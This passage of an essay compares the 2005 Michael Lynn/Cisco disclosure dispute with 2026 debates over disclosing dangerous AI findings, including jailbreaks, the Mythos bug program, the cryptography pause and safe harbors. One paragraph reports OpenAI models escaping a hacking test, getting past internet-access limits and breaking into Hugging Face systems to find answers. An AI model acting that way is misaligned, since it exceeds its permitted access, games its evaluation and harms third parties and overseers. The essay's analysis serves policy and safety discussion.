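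Of these attacks, only the Russian operation of 2021 involved running code through an overflow in IOS. By then researchers had been publishing on the subject for well over a decade, so Lynn's contribution cannot be separated from theirs. Attackers also had reasons unrelated to Lynn's talk to target routers. Timothy Keanini of the security firm nCircle, who attended the talk, told The Register (2005) that hackers would move to other targets as Microsoft made Windows harder to attack.

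The case that Lynn armed attackers is therefore weak, but that conclusion does not extend to every disclosure. Lynn kept his exploit to himself. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Hackers Exploit Cisco Expressway Vulnerability Soon After PoC Release* that somebody published exploit code in November 2026 for a flaw in Expressway, a Cisco product for video and voice calls, and that attackers used the flaw soon afterward to break into a Russian organization.

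### Lynn's career and Cisco's change of tone

By early November 2005, Lynn had a job at Juniper Networks, Cisco's main rival, according to eWeek's *Cisco IOS Hacker Finds Work at Juniper* (2005). Many people had thought he would struggle to find work in a business that values confidentiality. Zetter reported on November 7 that the FBI had closed its case. Moss told her that someone at ISS in Atlanta had called the bureau about stolen trade secrets while the companies were still negotiating with Lynn and Black Hat.

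Cisco changed its approach within a year. It had sponsored Black Hat before, but in 2006 it bought the most expensive sponsorship tier for the first time. A spokesman quoted by LinuxSecurity said the company wanted to show it was open to working with researchers. Cisco also held a party for attendees, and Lynn and some friends got in without an invitation, saying Cisco owed them a drink. Messmer (2006), in *Juniper researcher Michael Lynn crashes Cisco party at Black Hat*, reported that Cisco's staff reacted calmly. Lynn told her he had moved from looking for vulnerabilities to helping Juniper design its products.

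Sponsorship costs little, and it doesn't prove that Cisco handled the next difficult report any better. But the party Cisco threw for researchers makes it unlikely that the company wanted to keep them away.

### Later attempts to stop talks and papers

Moss feared that lawsuits would drive researchers underground, or lead them to publish under false names without telling the vendor first. Companies kept suing, and some of these disputes produced rulings, which Lynn's case had not.

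In July 2008 a Dutch court refused to stop Radboud University Nijmegen from publishing a paper on the Mifare Classic, a chip used in transit cards and building passes. The chip's manufacturer, NXP, had asked for the ban. The court gave weight to freedom of expression and reasoned that any damage to NXP would come from selling a flawed chip, not from the paper. The university had warned NXP months in advance.

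A month later Boston's transit agency sued three MIT students who were about to explain flaws in its fare cards at DEF CON. A federal judge issued a restraining order the day before, and the students did not give the talk, but the conference had already handed out their slides on CD. Ten days later another judge refused to extend the order. The agency had relied on a federal anti-hacking law against sending harmful code or information to a computer, and the judge thought the law probably did not cover speaking to an audience. Granick, who had moved to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, was among the students' lawyers.

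Researchers did not always win. In 2013 Volkswagen persuaded the English High Court to block a paper on the Megamos Crypto chip, which many carmakers used to stop thieves from starting a car without its key. The researchers had worked out the chip's secret algorithm from commercial software, and the judge thought the software's makers had probably obtained the algorithm improperly. The paper appeared in 2015 with one sentence removed.

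The two rulings of 2008 suggest that Cisco would have had trouble persuading a court to ban the talk on the grounds that it was dangerous. They are much less relevant to ISS's claim, because none of these researchers worked for the company that sued them or had signed a nondisclosure agreement with it, while Lynn had signed one with ISS. The English case is closer to Cisco's trade secret argument, since it also depended on how somebody had obtained the information.

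Moss had asked lawmakers and courts to clarify whether researchers may reverse engineer software under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law against breaking copy protection. In 2015 the Librarian of Congress approved an exemption for good-faith security research. The exemption doesn't protect researchers from breach-of-contract claims, so a company could still sue over a license like Cisco's.

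The fear of lawsuits has persisted. *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (Simpson, 2026) cites a 2016 survey by a US Commerce Department agency in which 60 percent of researchers said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a vendor. But 92 percent had used some form of coordinated disclosure, and those who went public instead had often done so after communication with the vendor broke down. The 60 percent figure reflects what researchers said they might do, so it is better evidence of worry than of flaws going unreported.

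### Microsoft and Cisco in 2026

Simpson wrote about the survey because of a dispute between Microsoft and a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse. In May 2026 the researcher published several unpatched Windows vulnerabilities, along with exploit code. The researcher claimed to have reported them to Microsoft first and alleged that the company had deleted the account used to submit reports. Microsoft answered that the disclosure had bypassed proper coordination and accused the researcher of enabling crime. It also invoked its Digital Crimes Unit and hinted at involving the police.

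Other researchers objected loudly, and many described their own frustrations with Microsoft's process. The company then said it did not intend to pursue people for doing or publishing security research, though it reserved the right to work with law enforcement when someone breaks the law and harms customers. Simpson, a former federal prosecutor, thinks Microsoft should have said so from the start.

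Microsoft had a stronger complaint than Cisco had in 2005. Nightmare Eclipse released working code for flaws that customers could not yet patch, whereas Lynn withheld his code and demonstrated a flaw that Cisco had already fixed. Yet Cisco went to court within hours, while Microsoft backed away from a threat. Treating a researcher as a criminal now seems to do a large vendor more harm than it did in 2005, although one dispute is weak evidence of a trend.

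Cisco changed how it tells customers about flaws, partly because AI models were finding them faster than customers could install the fixes. From July 2026 it moved from monthly to twice-monthly announcements, on the first and third Wednesdays, according to Axios' *Cisco revamps vulnerability disclosures for the AI era*. A week before each announcement, Cisco names the products that will need patches. This should help router operators, who have long had to test upgrades and plan for restarts.

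A second change gives customers less information. Cisco announced that it will no longer publish separate advisories for some flaws that its own staff find and that it considers less likely to be exploited and less harmful. Customers will learn that a release contains security fixes, and Cisco may publish a summary later. It will still give full details of critical flaws and those attackers are using.

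The September 2026 fixes may show the policy in practice. *Cisco patches three critical vulnerabilities as part of 'comprehensive internal security review'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported eight fixes. Seven were "umbrella" entries for IOS XR that affected every release, according to *Critical Cisco Nexus 9000 Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Remote Attackers Run Code* (The Hacker News, 2026). Each umbrella entry presumably covers a group of flaws.

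Publishing less can be sensible, since attackers also read advisories and customers who receive too many may overlook the urgent ones. But under such a policy, Cisco might well have published less about the IPv6 flaw of 2005. If Lynn was right, Cisco's own staff had found the flaw before he did, when the company believed that nobody could run code on IOS. Operators would have known that a release contained security fixes, but not that one of them prevented an attacker from taking over the router.

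## The case in arguments over disclosing dangerous AI findings

Nobody seems to have published an argument about AI that names Lynn, but people who write about disclosing AI findings do draw on older disputes in computer security. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, cite legal threats and lawsuits against academic security researchers. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, ask what AI researchers can learn from computer security's long argument over secrecy. Neither paper compares AI with Lynn's case, so the comparisons in this section go a step beyond the sources.

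### Flaws, abilities and bugs that AI finds

A dangerous AI finding can be any of these:

- A flaw in an AI system, which lets people get around its safeguards. The usual example is a jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model give help its developer trained it to refuse.
- A dangerous ability, which is something harmful that a model can do without malfunctioning, such as writing exploits.
- A flaw in other software that somebody found with an AI model.

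Lynn's finding most resembles a flaw in ordinary software, because one company owned the code and could correct it. Jailbreaks are fairly similar. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once, whereas Cisco had to wait for cautious router operators to install its patches. But one jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that developers share with competitors the reports they receive.

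The comparison is weakest for dangerous AI abilities. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a clearinghouse through which AI developers, US government agencies and other companies would share early warnings of such abilities. CERT had played a similar role for software since 1988. But CERT held back a report until a fix existed, and there may never be a fix for a model's ability to write exploits.

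### Findings without a patch

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that people in AI had borrowed conclusions from computer security that might not hold in their own field. Publishing a finding helps attackers if they can use it and would not soon have learned it anyway. It helps defenders if it leads to a remedy that people can easily adopt. For software, the balance often favors defenders because a vendor can write one patch for everyone. Much misuse of AI exploits people instead, for example by imitating a familiar voice on the telephone, and vendors can't fix that with a patch.

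Lynn's disclosure was an easy case by these tests. Cisco had already fixed the flaw he demonstrated, and it strengthened IOS against his general technique by November. Attackers got no exploit, and router owners could act on the warning the same week.

A dangerous ability may have none of these advantages. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can filter requests or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can copy them and run the model without the filters, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Lynn's slides could not be recalled either, but they only described an attack and left the reader a lot of work to do, while someone who downloads the weights of a dangerous model gets the ability itself.

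This is a strong argument against releasing weights and a much weaker one against warning people, because a company can announce that a model is dangerous without releasing it. The announcement still carries a risk, since rivals learn from it that such a model can be built, much as hackers learned from Lynn's talk that work on IOS could produce results. Lynn's example is a poor guide to whether to release the weights. The exception Schneier made in 2001, for critical systems that nobody can easily fix, fits better.

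Supporters of open release reply that what matters is how much a released model adds to the tools attackers already have. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and said existing research was not good enough to show how much models add. The same question applies to Lynn's disclosure, since FX had presented work on running code in IOS three years before him. But the answer for AI changes as models improve, and by the spring of 2026 at least one developer thought its new model was too good at hacking to release.

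### The Mythos flaws and the cryptography dispute

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Mythos only to selected companies, including Cisco, and vetted researchers, so that they could find and patch flaws before attackers had anything similar. Six weeks later they had found 23,019 vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects (Cimpanu, 2026, *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*).

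By then, developers had patched almost 100 of the 6,202 flaws with an actual or suspected rating of high or critical. Comparing that number with all 23,019 flaws would be misleading. Reviewers had so far confirmed more than 1,500 of the 6,202, so developers had patched fewer than one in fifteen of the confirmed serious flaws. The count came early, before many disclosure deadlines had passed.

Cimpanu expected patching to slow down because open-source maintainers were spending so much time sorting through AI-written bug reports. Jacob Aron, in a post that Cimpanu reproduced, suggested that if patching is the bottleneck, finding more flaws makes people less secure. He would be right if the flaws would otherwise have stayed hidden. But Lynn and Cisco apparently found the IPv6 flaw independently, and such independent discoveries should become common as more people get capable models.

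*Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, who wants governments, vendors and infrastructure operators to coordinate disclosure and invest in automated repair. That would be difficult to organize, given that in 2005 two companies, a conference and Lynn could not agree on whether one talk should go ahead.

The second dispute of 2026 concerns findings that the public has not seen. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) wrote that while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had told the government and consulted it closely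 on what to disclose and when. According to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the companies had not broken any encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

VandeHei reported that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work and that it was unclear whether all of them did. But unnamed sources told Reuters, in a story The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. They also said the agency was considering security clearances for such research and a requirement to show it important findings first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make these decisions. The joint statement does not mention a pause.

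Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, had objected to slowing the research. Her article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), appeared the day before the joint statement, which cites it. She agreed that people should disclose threats to working systems carefully, but argued that nobody can count on keeping mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few companies, and that encryption deserves confidence only if it withstands scrutiny. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

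| | Lynn, 2005 | Mythos, spring 2026 | Cryptography, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the flaw | Lynn, working for ISS; by his account Cisco found it first | Researchers and partner companies using Anthropic's model | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, while testing unreleased models |
| Who can fix it | Cisco, then each router's owner | The maintainers of each project, then its users | Everyone who runs the affected encryption |
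| Whether a fix existed | Yes for the flaw; for the technique, only from November | For almost 100 serious flaws after six weeks | Yes, but switching to it is slow |
| What the finders held back | The exploit | The model, and details of many flaws | The methods, the exact timeline and which encryption is weak |
| Who sought silence | Cisco and ISS | Anthropic, by its own choice | The NSA, which reportedly asked for a pause in research |

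Cisco and ISS wanted to stop one man from presenting finished research, whereas the NSA, if the reports are right, wanted the companies to stop doing the research. Goldwasser's argument depends on that distinction. Lynn's case provides some evidence about what happens when a company tries to prevent publication, but none about whether a pause in research would work.

The remedies differ too. A router owner who installed Cisco's patch was safe from the IPv6 flaw from then on. Changing encryption protects only future messages, because an attacker may have stored old ones and could decrypt them later. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years to move their own systems to the new standards, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Smaller organizations will probably take longer.

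### Do companies deny a danger until somebody demonstrates it?

Lynn said Cisco called code execution on IOS impossible and accepted that it could be done only after watching him do it. People who want outsiders to test AI models and show the results publicly could cite his account. AI companies also have commercial reasons to doubt bad news about their products. Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that evaluators have a conflict of interest when the company they evaluate chooses them.

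However, Cisco changed its mind in private. ISS showed Cisco the attack in Atlanta six weeks before the talk, so the public demonstration mainly informed customers. AI companies have also announced some dangers themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test of their hacking skills. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) describes how the models used an unknown vulnerability to get past limits on their internet access. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosted data related to the test, to look for the answers. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and could have announced it first, which makes OpenAI's disclosure weaker evidence of candor.

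Companies may also have less reason to deny a dangerous ability than to deny a flaw, because the ability makes a model sound powerful, while a security flaw doesn't help sell a router. Public demonstrations by outsiders are therefore probably most useful for jailbreaks and other failures of safeguards, which only embarrass the company.

### Does secrecy fail?

Loeb wrote in 2005 that suing Lynn made Cisco look like a bully and drew extra attention to its vulnerability. Secrecy about the cryptographic findings also attracted attention. Neither the companies nor the government said which standards were weak. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026), people online responded to the lack of detail with rumors that widely used encryption was completely broken and that banks were days or weeks from being exposed.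 Reuters reported that the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the government's announcement.

But the secret had held for months until then, according to VandeHei, who wrote that the companies and the administration had been talking since the summer. The methods are still secret. Similarly, in 2005, Lynn's slides spread within days, but the exploit he kept to himself never surfaced. Hiding that a problem exists seems harder than hiding the working details. These cases may still exaggerate how often secrecy fails, since nobody hears about the attempts that succeed.

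Hall and colleagues concede that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on this because the flaw remains whether or not anyone publishes an attack. Their objection applies to Cisco's routers and to weak encryption. It has much less force against withholding a dangerous model, because most attackers can't reach a model that stays on its developer's servers.

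That protection lasts only until somebody else builds a similar model or steals the first one. Schneier argued in 2005 that no law against disclosure could cover every country where researchers live. He advised vendors to work with the researchers who come to them and to assume that others will publish without warning. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly wrote in their statement that American labs are not the only ones. But far fewer people can train a leading AI model than could buy a router in 2005 and try to repeat Lynn's work.

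### Legal threats and safe harbors

Cisco's license forbade customers to reverse-engineer its software, and AI companies similarly restrict research through their terms of service. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that the leading companies' terms prohibited independent testing for most of the sensitive flaws in their models. Researchers had lost their accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Longpre's team concluded from discussions with colleagues that such risks gave researchers a reason to choose milder topics or share their findings only with close contacts.

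They asked companies to promise a legal and a technical safe harbor. The legal one would protect people from lawsuits if they tested models in good faith and followed the company's disclosure policy. The technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. A company could let universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies, so that it could not favor friendly researchers, or it could give people a transparent way to appeal.

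A researcher needs an account to study a model on a company's servers, and the company can end the work by closing that account, without going to court. Cisco never had this power over Lynn, because ISS could study a router for months whether or not Cisco approved.

Companies can answer that a criminal and a researcher may type the same prompts, so a promise to leave researchers alone could also protect people posing as researchers. Vetting reduces that risk but may exclude people without connections. A company's promise also cannot override criminal law. Longpre and colleagues noted in 2026 that if a model generates images of child sexual abuse, even possessing them as evidence may be illegal.

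The legal risk has eased somewhat since 2005. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025), Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler judge that the long-standing legal risks to such research are now better understood and in some respects considerably smaller. But Hall and colleagues wrote in 2025 that uncertain and inconsistent policies still put AI researchers at risk.

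*FLARE-AI* addresses a more basic problem, that researchers often do not know where to report a flaw. Of the 12 reporting systems it compares, only three accepted anonymous reports, while nine allowed public disclosure. The paper presents a form, built after consulting 49 experts, that can send one report to many developers and coordinating bodies at once. It describes AI as decades behind ordinary software in reporting flaws, and it still calls safe harbor protections essential.

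Neither remedy would have helped Lynn much. ISS reached Cisco easily, and the conflict began long after Cisco had the report. A safe harbor from Cisco might have removed Cisco's claim over the license. But ISS had the stronger claim, under Lynn's nondisclosure agreement, and a vendor's promise to outside researchers does not release an employee from an agreement with his employer.

### Employees who want to warn the public

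In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

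California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to deal with critical safety risks at the largest AI developers when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 does not protect employees who go to the press or disclose their concerns at a conference. In 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal law to protect AI whistleblowers.

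European law goes further by protecting some public disclosures. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. It protects an employee who goes public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the employee has good reason to believe that the public is in imminent danger.

Lynn would probably not have qualified under rules like these, even if they had covered routers. Nobody has shown that Cisco broke a law by informing its customers late. Lynn is not known to have gone to a government agency before the talk, and the worm he feared depended on software that Cisco had not yet released.

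Employers can argue that an employee often knows only some of the facts, and that confidentiality may protect the public as well as the company. If somebody at Anthropic or OpenAI publicly named the weak encryption, foreign intelligence services would know what to attack, and most users could not switch for months. A confidential report to a government agency avoids that danger, but the agency may have its own interests. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it can benefit from a weakness unknown to others. An employee who distrusted its handling of the findings would have to report to somebody else, and in California that could be the state attorney general.
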